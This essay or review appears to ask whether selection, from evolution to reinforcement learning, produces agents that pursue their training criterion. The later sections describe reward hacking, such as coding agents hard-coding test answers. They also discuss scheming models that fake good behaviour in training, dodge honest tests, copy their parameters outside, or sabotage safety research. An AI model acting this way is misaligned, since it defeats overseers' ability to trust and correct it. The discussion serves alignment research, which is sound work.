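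Sorg and colleagues designed these grids to expose particular weaknesses and chose rewards that might compensate for them, so we can't tell from the results how often stand-ins help in general. But they got a similar result on a standard problem they hadn't designed, in which a learner has to swing a jointed arm above a line. A reward for height helped at every setting except the one with the crudest representation of the arm's position.

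### When a changed reward leaves the best policy alone

Some changes to a reward are guaranteed to be harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered adding a bonus each time an agent moves from one state $s$ to another, $s'$. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, called its potential, and set the bonus to

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

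Here $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, is the agent's discount factor for each step it has to wait. With this bonus, the best policy for the new reward is also best for the old one. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Each state's potential enters the total once when the agent arrives and once, with the opposite sign, when it leaves. If the potentials are bounded and the agent carries on for ever, only the first one remains:

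$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Suppose the delivery robot starts 10 metres from the door, the potential is minus its distance in metres, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Moving a metre forward brings an immediate bonus of 1.09, and moving a metre back brings a penalty of 0.89. The discounted total is 10 whether the robot stands still for ever, getting 0.1 per step, or drives straight to the door and stays there. The bonus gives immediate feedback on progress without changing which plan is best overall.

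A reward for moving forward without an equal penalty for moving back doesn't cancel in this way, so the robot could collect it endlessly by driving back and forth. Something like this happened in 1998 to a simulated agent learning to ride a bicycle. Its trainers rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

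They also prove a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. The penalty for thirst and the taste for novelty are both of this other kind. A bird can go on collecting reward for novelty, and nothing cancels it out. Both worked because the further assumptions held in the grids, for example that thirst prevents eating. If the bird that couldn't see worms suddenly could, it would still get up to 0.989 for a novel action and only 0.147 for a worm. A bonus based on a potential is safe in new conditions too, because it cancels out however the world responds to the agent's actions.

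A potential works more like advice than a goal. Wiewiora (2011) proves that, for several common methods, a learner with this kind of bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. The bonus therefore has the same effect as changing the initial estimates, which experience can correct. When an agent plans only a few steps ahead, most of the potentials again cancel, leaving a score for the last state it can foresee. Deep Blue likewise scored the chess positions where its search stopped.

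Natural selection isn't restricted to potentials, and human tastes may not behave like advice, though de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that they partly do. On this view, the brain's reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, not the thing a person is trying to get. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. But if the signal misleads systematically, as when sweetness stands in for healthy eating, learning from the signal alone won't correct the error. Even if de Font-Reaulx is right, better information would bring people closer to whatever their minds treat as valuable, which may not be fitness, the selection criterion.

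### When the criterion becomes a feasible goal

Selection favours stand-in goals when feedback on the criterion is slow, when the agent knows little about what affects it, and when thinking ahead takes a lot of effort. It also matters which parts of the environment stay stable. If a problem stays the same for long enough, selection can fix the best action directly, as Robson and Robalino note, and the agent needs no goal. If the location of food changes but its effect on reproduction does not, a taste for food works well. But if that effect changes too, as it did for people when sugar became cheap, the taste becomes a poor guide, and only an agent that cares about the effect itself will adjust.

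An agent can feasibly pursue the criterion once it knows what it is selected for and can predict, with little effort, which actions will raise its score. Knowing the criterion alone isn't enough. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, the ignorant agent that wanted only success knew its goal but still did worse than the one with a taste for eating. This matters for language models because some of them know a good deal about how their graders work and may also be able to predict what those graders will reward.

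Even then, selection may not remove the stand-ins, because it acts against them only to the extent that they reduce the agent's success. In the fruit example, a fully informed agent whose taste for eating has a strength of 1/3 succeeds 5.6 percentage points less often than one that wants only success. The gap shrinks to 0.5 points at a strength of 0.1 and to 0.02 points at a strength of 0.02. Selection against a weak taste is therefore very weak. Such a taste does little harm while conditions stay the same, because it changes the agent's choice only when the options are nearly equal. It would matter more if the agent encountered something that satisfied the taste far more strongly than anything it met during selection.

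## Is evolution good evidence about trained AI systems?

Natural selection gave humans goals that stand in for fitness, partly because feedback on fitness is slow and early humans didn't know what raised it. Whether AI training will do the same depends on how closely it resembles natural selection. Some critics of the comparison think humans do pursue what selection favoured, while others think AI training is so different that the human case hardly matters.

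### Is fitness a target at all?

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, discusses Kaj Sotala's objection that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and is not what selection aims at. For example, most peppered moths in England were light until factory soot blackened the trees. Birds then found dark moths harder to see, and dark moths took over until the air became cleaner and light ones returned. A biologist can calculate each colour's fitness at every stage, but the number measures only how strongly selection favoured that colour. *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* likewise argues that four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, can each be understood as measuring the intensity of selection.

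On this view, selection favoured particular desires, such as those for food, sex and children, rather than a desire for inclusive fitness, and people still have those desires. If developers train an AI on one constant task, the right comparison is with the desire for children, which most people have kept.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to show that organisms behave as if they maximise a single quantity. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) reviews this attempt. Grafen proved links between describing a population by its changing gene frequencies and describing it as individuals whose traits each maximise some function, within the limits of what is possible for that individual. These proofs don't identify the function. In 2006 Grafen showed that inclusive fitness approximately fills this role in social behaviour, provided that the effects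 of different individuals on someone's reproduction add up. Lehmann and Rousset replied in 2014 that many different functions could fill it. Paternotte concludes that nothing guarantees that individuals in general behave like maximisers. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends Grafen's project to populations whose size fluctuates, but leaves explicit results about maximisation to future work.

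Much of the difficulty arises because an organism's success depends on what others do. Wild and West give an example in which young animals either stay in their birth group, where they compete with relatives for a fixed number of breeding places, or leave for another group and may die on the way. Suppose that a fifth of those that leave die, and that relatedness within a group is fixed at one half, though in the full model it depends on how many leave. Leaving then raises an animal's inclusive fitness if no others leave, because its relatives gain a good deal from the reduced competition, but lowers it if 90% of the others leave, because few relatives remain to benefit. When about 65% leave, leaving makes no difference to inclusive fitness. Selection therefore favours leaving in one population and staying in another, even though average fitness is the same in both because the number of breeding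 places is fixed.

The philosopher Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines Grafen's argument and the problems this kind of dependence causes. Suppose a low bush among other bushes produces 10 seeds. A plant that grows a trunk can shade those bushes and produce 12, but growing a trunk uses resources that could have gone into seeds, so a tree among other trees produces only 7. A bush among trees produces 4. A plant therefore produces more seeds with a trunk whatever its neighbours do, so trees take over and average output falls from 10 seeds to 7. Selection has made the population less fertile, even though each tree produces as many seeds as it can given its neighbours.

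*Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* therefore treats maximisation as relative to what everyone else is doing: a stable strategy is the one that spreads best in a population already using it. Sometimes no such strategy exists. For example, some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote to it. Once only immune bacteria are left, those that stop making the toxin save energy and take over. Then those that make neither replace them, and toxin-makers can invade again. Paternotte also tests an approach by Okasha and Johannes Martens, who start from particular social situations where individuals do act as maximisers and examine whether this still holds when the situation changes. Paternotte concludes that individuals are unlikely to maximise the same function in all of them.

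Many biologists use inclusive fitness anyway. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that a fully general proof is technically difficult but defend the concept as a way of organising research. Birch doubts that selection reliably brings organisms close to any optimum, because this depends on environmental stability, chance and the trait's genetics. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed replacing inclusive fitness with a measure that also counts the help an individual receives, but Wild and West reject their proposal.

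The objection is right that "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is loose shorthand, but the traits that selection favours can change while the criterion stays the same. Each time the moths changed colour, selection favoured the colour that hid them from birds and so let them leave more offspring. Similarly, a program that learns chess by playing against itself needs new tactics as its opponent improves, but the criterion is still winning.

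The fact that humans have kept their old wants is not reassuring either. The delivery robot with the stand-in goal also keeps its goal after someone repaints the door, so it takes the parcel to the neighbour. The objection is still right that developers have one advantage. They can decide what to reward and hold it fixed, whereas in nature the best behaviour keeps changing with the environment and with what rivals do.

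### A successful species

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that critics should judge evolution by its final result, measured in gene copies. By that measure, humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape. Cannell thinks making people consciously calculate their fitness would have been a poor design. Evolution instead gave them many overlapping drives, and in Cannell's view it doesn't matter that these often fail in individuals as long as the species flourishes. Cannell also notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, so the existence of contraception did not stop the population from growing.

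Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to turn a species against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped having children once they became intelligent enough. We have found none, but this is weak evidence because humans may be the first species to reach this stage. If so, we can't infer from the absence of ruins how often such species fail. Another problem, which Cannell acknowledges, is that we could not be here to ask the question if our own ancestors had failed.

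Commenters on the essay dispute the score because natural selection compares individuals with their rivals. One imagines a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, while each copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. The gene spreads to the whole species even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have made the population larger. Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread while harming the organism. The commenter accepts that selection between species exists but thinks nearly all selection happens within them.

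A different reply accepts Cannell's account of the past but asks what people would do with better technology. They might edit their genes freely or move their minds onto computers, and many would see nothing wrong with either. Cannell answers that predictions are not evidence, and that it is circular to argue that alignment is hard by assuming humans will abandon their genes. That is a fair point about outcomes, but what people want now is evidence about what they would choose later. As one commenter points out, developers who looked inside an AI and found it plotting to kill them wouldn't have to wait for the attempt before drawing conclusions.

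It is less clear what would count as abandoning the criterion. A population of uploaded minds would have no fitness if fitness means copies of DNA molecules, but it might have an enormous amount if fitness means passing on heritable information in any form. Human history so far fits both definitions equally well. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay that rejects most uses of the analogy, argues for something like the second. It says that selection favours the spread of inherited traits, whatever carries them, because otherwise animals would gain from packing extra copies of their genome into every cell, which would take almost no extra resources. This weakens the thought experiment about parents who would happily replace their children's DNA, since the children might still pass on the same traits. It doesn't affect the evidence from sperm banks, because a man who declines to donate passes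 on less under either definition.

Cannell is right that humans have not failed so far by any measure based on population. That is a fair answer to anyone who cites humans as a total failure. However, Cannell counts anything well short of extinction as success. Past success shows that the stand-in goals worked under past conditions, but not what people would choose once technology lets them satisfy those goals without reproducing.

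### Learning within a lifetime

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) objects to comparing AI development with human evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction, which Soares illustrated with human evolution, that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour will not. Pope attributes the human version to a peculiarity of evolution. Natural selection makes one small change per generation, while every brain learns for a lifetime, and in most species all that learning is lost at death. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, so even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would advance some 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers cannot make a comparable gain by preserving lost learning, because they already use most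 of their computing to train one large network rather than to search through designs for learners.

Pope argues that a developer would repeat the human outcome for the same reasons only by making three foolish choices: building a learner whose own training signal makes no reference to human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, and leaving it entirely unsupervised. Pope therefore thinks the human case teaches little about the safety of AI systems built without these mistakes.

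Pope applies the same idea to goals. A brain learns throughout its life, so an ancient human and a modern one are more like two training runs of the same program on different data. People usually describe them instead as one system, trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. If Pope is right, a difference between what ancient and modern humans want is little evidence of how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

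This distinction is not entirely clear-cut. A woman who was thirty when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 had grown up without it, and she didn't need a new upbringing to start using it. But her brain was still learning, so she isn't a clear example of a system trained once and then deployed unchanged.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and compares the genome to a program's code and a human lifetime to a training run. To show what remains of the argument, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a reward for sweet food and a penalty for injury, tested them in Africa and left. Returning in 2025, Ev would find people taking drugs to suppress their hunger, satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games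 indoors, and caring intensely about the position of Jupiter. Although Ev designed every drive, Ev could not have foreseen these behaviors, because people kept inventing new options for themselves.

In this version, the brain's own reward signals shape a person's goals through reinforcement, so the selection criterion is those signals rather than fitness. People mostly don't pursue them. Byrnes doesn't want to take cocaine, and thinks that any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts otherwise is wrong. Most people avoid drugs that they know would produce intense reward, and care instead about the friends, children and projects that have been rewarding in the past. But some people do pursue the reward, and Byrnes thinks that culture drifts that way as technology improves. Ice cream, social media and fentanyl all trigger innate drives more directly than what came before them. The evidence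 from humans therefore gives some support to both sides in the dispute over whether reward becomes a goal.

The better analogy does not support the reassuring version of the inference, because it is another case in which learners mostly pursue things that correlated with the criterion. The fifth premise, that the criterion matches the intended goal, also fails here, since the rewards Ev chose were a good guide to fitness in ancient Africa but are a bad one now. However, the gap between what the learner pursues and its criterion does look smaller, because the things people love usually keep rewarding them, whereas a happy childless life may do nothing for their fitness.

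Even human learning may not be good evidence about AI. Pope says only that it is more informative than evolution, which is a very low bar. Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn somewhat as brains do, and expects them to differ in important ways from today's language models. One commenter on Pope's essay asks whether models that reason at length before answering have recreated the kind of fast inner learner that evolution produced. Another replies that training can adjust the reasoning itself, and that the network isn't reset after each chain of thought, so it keeps what it has learned about human values.

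### Direct adjustment and correction

Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that no genome could specify a brain that would reliably grow up, in any environment, to want something as abstract as fitness. If so, evolution's failure to produce such a brain isn't surprising and is little evidence about trained AI systems. The failure would be a fair warning if developers tried to give an AI its goals only by choosing the network's design and a few training settings, but they all use gradient descent, which sets the network's connections directly. A character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* points out that engineers constantly succeed in training networks for very specific tasks.

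But finer control helps only with faults that affect the score, and the delivery robot would earn a full score in training with any of its three possible goals.

The designers' greater advantage is that they can change the conditions. If they suspect that the robot is following the colour, they can repaint the door to check, then train the robot with doors of every colour. Natural selection could not test early humans with contraceptives and ice cream before these became common. Designers still have to think of the right test and reward the right behaviour in it. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model not to refuse questions from one year and then the next, it still refused questions from the year after that.

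Pope is optimistic that such corrections will last. The essay lists eight methods for shaping or checking a model's behaviour and eleven recent advances in capability. Pope predicts that hardly any advance will ruin any method, even though the researchers behind the advances weren't trying to keep the methods working, and suggests testing this on randomly chosen pairs of an advance and a method. Where an advance does interfere with a method, Pope expects ordinary engineering to fix the problem. The main exception is methods for examining a network's internal workings, because a new design may work differently inside. The prediction covers the kinds of advances known in 2023, but not systems that keep learning after release.

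That case worries Byrnes, who separates testing before release from supervision afterwards. Testing can't provide much confidence about a system that keeps discovering new ideas and options. Byrnes notes that we have watched people closely for thousands of years and still can't say what humanity will be like in the distant future. Supervision should help more, because developers can check on their systems continually and retrain them when something goes wrong, whereas Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years. This works only as long as people can follow what the systems are doing, and Byrnes doubts that they will always be able to.

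Developers can correct a stand-in goal much faster than natural selection can, and this difference weakens the comparison between evolution and AI training more than any other. Natural selection can correct such a goal by favouring people who want more children, but this takes many generations, and technology changes within one. Developers can respond in days. They lose this advantage if tests never reveal the stand-in goal, or if the system has become able to prevent the correction.

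### Knowing the criterion

One of the main reasons selection gave animals stand-in goals is that animals, including early humans, could not represent fitness or work out what would increase it. This reason applies less and less to AI, because language models' initial training includes text about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites, often before any reinforcement learning begins, and the models can describe how developers train systems like them.

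Defenders of the analogy can answer that people now understand fitness and still don't want it, as Soares pointed out in the case of eating. This is good evidence that understanding a criterion isn't enough to make someone adopt it. But people learned about natural selection only after it had shaped their wants, and in the few generations since, selection has had almost no time to act on differences between people who aim at fitness and people who only know about it. A language model may understand its criterion while training is still changing its motives, and the human case provides no evidence about what happens then.

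This difference weakens the analogy, but it isn't reassuring. A coding agent that understands its scoring can work out what output any faulty tests will accept, and training will reward it for producing that output. Knowledge of the criterion therefore makes the third step of the inference, that the system's goal is the criterion, more likely to hold. It raises the likelihood of the intended goal much less, because the model can also understand what its developers want, but training rewards it for acting on that understanding only where the score agrees. Someone who rejects the evolutionary argument because AI systems understand their training therefore has reason to worry less about stand-in goals and more about the scanner-seeking robot.

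### What a single case can establish

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that selection always produces systems that pursue its criterion, and none of the five objections changes that. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this, though it argues that nothing much stronger follows.

A single case is very weak evidence of how often the inference fails. Suppose we treat humans and a future AI as random draws from the same class of selected planners, and start by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After one failure, there is a 95% chance that the rate lies between 16% and 99%. Even this range overstates how much we can learn about AI from humans, because the differences in training give good reason to doubt that the two belong to the same class.

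The human case is no better a guide to how badly things go when the inference fails. Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether humans are a triumph for their genes or a warning, largely because they disagree about the future. One commenter on Cannell's essay asks how likely a trained system is to fail catastrophically at what its reward function measures if nobody takes special care. The commenter won't give a general answer without knowing how the system learns, but guesses about 50% for the kind of AI they expect. Evolution can't settle whether that guess is closer to the truth than the 90% or more that the commenter thinks Soares might say.

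*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution as evidence about AI today to estimating casualties in the Ukraine war from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million. That fact might be a reasonable starting point before a war begins, but once it is underway, even poor reports from the war itself are much better evidence. In 2005 there were no AI systems capable enough to study, so a broad analogy may have been the best evidence available. Researchers can now train a system on a known criterion, change its surroundings and see what it does.

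## When would reinforcement learning produce a system that pursues its reward?

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses reward to adjust a policy, and researchers disagree about whether the adjusted policy will tend to pursue reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes two camps. One predicts that powerful AI systems will pursue reward for its own sake. The other replies that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a system, suited to particular situations, and that the system needn't aim at reward at all. Sceptics set out this second view in detail in 2022, and much of the later argument responds to it.

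### Reward as reinforcement

Under the sceptics' strict test, a system counts as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. The delivery robot that signals the scanner by radio and leaves the parcel in the depot behaves like one. Because the test is based only on choices, a system with no concept of reward could pass it out of habit.

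Their main argument is that training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, whether or not those computations were about reward. In the policy-gradient rule, reward only scales a change to the network's parameters, and the network may never receive it as an input. For a cleaning robot, the strengthened computations are probably about rubbish and bins. Similarly, when a person eats pizza, the taste strengthens thoughts like "the shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends", because those thoughts led to the pizza. The taste strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

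Suppose the robot discovers that its rewards come from a button that its trainer presses. It can work out that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again. But it chooses actions that it expects to leave less rubbish on the floor, and it would stop cleaning if pressing the button became a habit. A robot clever enough to foresee this has a reason to leave the button alone. Sceptics think people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

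Some RL algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. An agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave many actions untried, and training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this point to motives, arguing that exploration determines which of them the reward function ever evaluates.

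These arguments show that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of RL. They are less convincing as a forecast, which depends on what the system is thinking about when the reward arrives. In 2022, sceptics asked why an agent early in training would think "putting this away will earn reward", any more than "putting this away will make the wall blue". That is a fair question about a robot that starts from random parameters. But a language model has read about rewards and graders before RL begins, so thoughts about reward may already influence its actions. By 2025, sceptics had accepted that RL could strengthen such thoughts, and that a model might act out a stereotype of reward-seeking AI learned from its training text.

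### Planners and inner learners

The 2022 argument covers policies trained without a built-in planner. Other systems search through possible plans, predict the reward of each and carry out the best, so they pursue predicted reward by design. The sceptics treat AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans this way with unlimited computing power, as a reward maximiser, though they doubt that any real training process approaches it. A planner's predictions can also be wrong. If the delivery robot's predictor has learned that parcels score when they reach a blue door, and the correct door is repainted green, the robot will take the parcel to the neighbour's blue door and score less than it predicted.

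The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that a policy trained without a planner may also learn to seek reward during each episode. Suppose that every training episode offers two levers, one of which gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and that the policy can see its rewards but not which lever is which. A policy that ignores the rewards gets one on half of its pulls. A policy that stays with a lever after a reward and switches after a failure spends 90% of its time on the better lever and gets a reward on 82% of its pulls. Training therefore favours sensitivity to reward, although the training program does no planning. Staying and switching is still just a habit, but with more levers and odds that drift, the best policies have to estimate how much reward each lever gives and choose accordingly. It is hard to deny that such a policy pursues its reward.

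Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith make a different argument, about systems that understand how their developers train them. Such a system may find that working out what will score well, and doing that, succeeds in every task, whereas a motive to tidy up brings no reward when the task is to write a sonnet. This answers the sceptics on their own terms, because thinking about what will score well precedes reward in many different situations, so training would strengthen it repeatedly. The argument depends on the system having such thoughts and scoring better when it acts on them.

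### Does reward hacking show that models want reward?

By 2025, language models often earned reward in ways their developers hadn't intended, for instance by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Many people took this as evidence against the sceptics, who replied that "reward hacking" had come to mean two things. A system may try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, say by overwriting its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Or it may find an unintended solution to the task, such as code that returns the expected answers. Nearly all the observed cases were of the second kind, and a mere habit of getting tests to pass could produce them.

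A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it values reward itself. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward itself, but it may also be seeking reward as a means to some other goal, imitating text about AI, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

The distinction is sound, but it leaves the sceptics with a narrower claim than it first appears. They still predict that ordinary RL won't produce a system that, across varied tasks, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time by interfering with the reward signal. Their 2022 test did not mention interference. A model might infer that its grader checks only a few cases and therefore write code that handles only those cases. Such a model is a reward-seeker, meaning that it represents its grader or its reward and its beliefs about what earns reward guide its behaviour. It would not count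 against the prediction, because it doesn't interfere with the reward signal. But its goal is the selection criterion, or close to it, as the third step of the inference claims.

### The coding agent's causal graph

*The behavioral selection model*, published in December 2025, tries to combine these positions in one framework. It treats an AI as a mixture of cognitive patterns, computations that influence what the AI does. One can measure a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. This definition is loose enough to cover both "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" and plans for the distant future.

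The essay's main tool is a causal graph. The coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. In the graph, arrows run from the agent's actions to passing correct tests, passing faulty tests and getting a high score from the other model. All of these lead to reward on the episode. Reward leads to influence in deployment, because training strengthens the patterns that produced the rewarded actions. That influence leads to whatever the AI then brings about, such as a large number of paperclips in the long run.

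To predict whether training will favour a motivation, we find what it aims at on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim competently would also increase influence in deployment. Sometimes the answer depends on the means available. Suppose an agent wants a high reward figure in the log files. If it can edit the files directly, it can raise the figure without affecting the reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. But if it can raise the figure only by passing more tests, it also earns more reward in training, which strengthens the motivation.

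Very different motivations do equally well on this graph. Fitness-seekers, of which a reward-seeker is the simplest example, want to be selected or want something that directly causes selection. An influence-seeker instead chooses whatever will give it the most influence in deployment. The reward-seeker and the influence-seeker behave differently when developers run an "honest test", in which they credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker takes the reward, even though it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while the influence-seeker gives up the reward to avoid being found out.

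The essay defines schemers as AIs that want some consequence of being selected. For example, a schemer that wants to make paperclips seeks high reward in training so that it will have influence in deployment, which it can use to gain power and make paperclips. A schemer's final goal could be almost anything, as long as the goal extends far enough into the future for power to be useful.

A patchwork of narrower motives can also earn full reward. For example, one motive makes the agent pass correct tests, another makes it pass faulty tests when there are any, and a third makes it flatter the scoring model. With the right weights, these motives together produce exactly the behaviour that scores best. Each motive only has to correlate with reward in the few situations where it is active, so a patchwork can include habits and rules as well as goals.

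| Motivation | Earns full reward in training? | Response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Yes | Takes the reward |
| Influence-seeker | Yes | Declines, to protect its influence |
| Schemer | Yes, unless another route serves its goal better | Declines, if it sees what is going on |
| Patchwork | Yes, with the right weights | Depends on its parts |
| Passes only the correct tests, as intended | No | Declines |

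The third step can therefore be true of a system with a perfect score, as it is for the reward-seeker, or false, as it is for the patchwork. The schemer is harder to classify because it pursues the criterion throughout training, but only as a means, and drops it when something else works better. It might then copy its own parameters to an outside computer, bargain with its developers, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. These moves can get it caught, and a schemer that often mistakes a test for a real opportunity will tend to be trained away, so the essay suggests that schemers may score slightly below the maximum in practice.

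In terms of this graph, sceptics expect a patchwork and their opponents expect a fitness-seeker. The score alone doesn't favour either view.

### Simplicity, speed and other tie-breakers

When several motivations earn the same reward, which one the network learns depends on everything else that shapes it. The essay calls these other influences an implicit prior, and they favor different motivations.

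A single general motive can guide good behaviour in every task, so it may need fewer parameters than a separate motive for each. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, whereas few goals are close to selection itself. Carlsmith discusses at length the counting argument that this makes schemers more likely. The argument's strength depends on whether training resembles a random draw from all the goals that would work, and there is no strong reason to think that it does.

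Pressure for speed favours reward-seekers and agents that act on habit over schemers. Before starting a task, a schemer that wants paperclips has to reason that power would help it make them and that getting reward now would help it gain power. A reward-seeker can skip most of this reasoning, and an agent acting on habit can skip all of it. But a schemer can also store its conclusions as habits and reconsider them only when something unusual happens, which would save most of the time.

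A schemer might turn into a reward-seeker. If all it ever does in training is get reward, whatever makes it want anything else has no effect on its score, and further training may gradually remove it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests another reason why pretending to be well-behaved may be hard to sustain. If a sincere motive and a scheming one both support the same good behaviour, but the scheming one occasionally leads to defection, the sincere motive predicts the rewarded actions slightly better. Training may then strengthen it at the scheming motive's expense, even if it started out much weaker.

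Developers also describe the behaviour they want in documents and demonstrations, which makes the intended motivation prominent before RL starts. A system with this motivation loses some reward wherever the grader is wrong, but a few minor unintended motives might make up the difference. Even if they don't, the intended motivation can still remain dominant if it was much stronger than the alternatives at the start, since training stops before behaviour is perfect.

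The strongest argument against a patchwork of motives, each suited to different tasks, is that the agent may keep meeting new kinds of task. When it has no suitable motive for a task but knows what would score well, training strengthens whatever makes it act on that knowledge, which might be fitness-seeking or scheming. Similarly, when language models learn from text, general patterns receive more updates than the memory of any one document because they help with every document. This argument holds only if new kinds of reward keep appearing. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each may be enough.

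Another possibility is hard to represent in the graph. Suppose an agent that wants to do what its developers want loses reward because it refuses to hard-code an answer to a faulty test. Training could make the agent care less about the developers' wishes, or it could leave that motivation unchanged and make the agent believe that the developers like hard-coded answers. The two resulting agents would behave identically until someone convinced them that the developers don't like hard-coded answers. Then only the second agent would stop hard-coding them.

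### Selection by the developers

The discussion so far has treated reward as the only selection pressure. In practice, companies also test a model before they release it, and change the training if they dislike the results. *The behavioral selection model* treats this as a second round of selection, which often works against the first. A pure reward-seeker does well in training but may then fail an honest test, so its survival no longer depends on reward alone. A model that pursues a patchwork of stand-ins for reward has the same problem.

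Developers hope this second round selects for the motives they intended, and it may. But influence-seekers and schemers also benefit from passing inspection, and will pass if they can tell when someone is inspecting them. If developers respond to each bad result by training on something close to the test, they may produce a model that behaves well mainly in tests.

Developers can also change the first round of training. They can make the graders more accurate, or change the training instructions to match what the graders reward. If the instructions permit a shortcut, taking it no longer conflicts with following them, so training is less likely to weaken the motive to follow instructions. A third approach, process-based supervision, rewards an agent's individual steps according to how good they look to a supervisor, instead of rewarding the result. This makes wanting the result a less reliable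 route to reward. It doesn't help against schemers, which will do whatever earns reward, including taking steps that look good to the supervisor.

### A head start for the less rewarding strategy

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, gives an example of how much a starting tendency can matter when the rewards are unequal. A model can attempt a task faithfully, which earns an average reward of 0.8 because some tasks are too hard for it, or it can hack, which always earns 1. Otherwise it fails and earns 0. As in the earlier example of three robot types mixed into one policy, ordinary gradient ascent pushes each strategy up or down by its probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward.

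Suppose that at the start of training the model works faithfully 10% of the time for a reward of 0.8, hacks 1% of the time for a reward of 1, and otherwise fails and gets 0. The average reward is 0.09. The push towards each behaviour is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is $0.1 \times 0.71 = 0.071$ for faithful work and $0.01 \times 0.91 = 0.0091$ for hacking. Faithful work gets nearly eight times the push, despite its lower reward, because the model does it ten times as often.

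That advantage disappears once the failures have gone. With faithful work at 99% and hacking at 1%, the average reward is 0.802. Faithful work earns slightly less than this and hacking earns much more, so hacking begins to spread. In this model, enough training always ends in hacking, but stopping earlier can leave the faithful strategy dominant.

Luck also matters, because real training estimates these pushes from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point produced very different results, depending on what the model tried first. Even a start that led to faithful work under the exact equations sometimes led to hacking. Luck can also steer a system away from hacking. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of an agent that is caught and penalised for a hack a few times early on and never tries it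 again, although a subtler version would have earned reward. This limits what the paper's model can forecast, because a graph of a single episode can't represent a long chain of such accidents.

### When does reasoning about reward take over?

*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a toy model of how a rare habit of thinking about reward could become the normal one. In each attempt at a task, the model either reasons about how to get reward and acts on it, with probability $p$, or does not. If it does, its expected reward is $s$, the reward-seeking skill. If it doesn't, its expected reward is $\ell$, the local skill, which consists of knacks that work on that task and perhaps nowhere else. Overall, its expected reward is

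$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

The difference $s - \ell$ is the skill gap. Thinking about reward might help, for example, by drawing attention to what the grader checks.

Training can change $p$, $s$ and $\ell$, and the model describes each of them by an underlying number that can range freely while the quantity itself stays between 0 and 1. Call these numbers $z$, $x$ and $y$. If training follows the slope of expected reward, then for a single task

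$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s-\ell)$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as the skill gap is positive. Each skill improves with practice, so the reward-seeking skill hardly improves while $p$ is small. The constants $\alpha$, called learnabilities in the essay, determine how much each skill improves for a given amount of practice.

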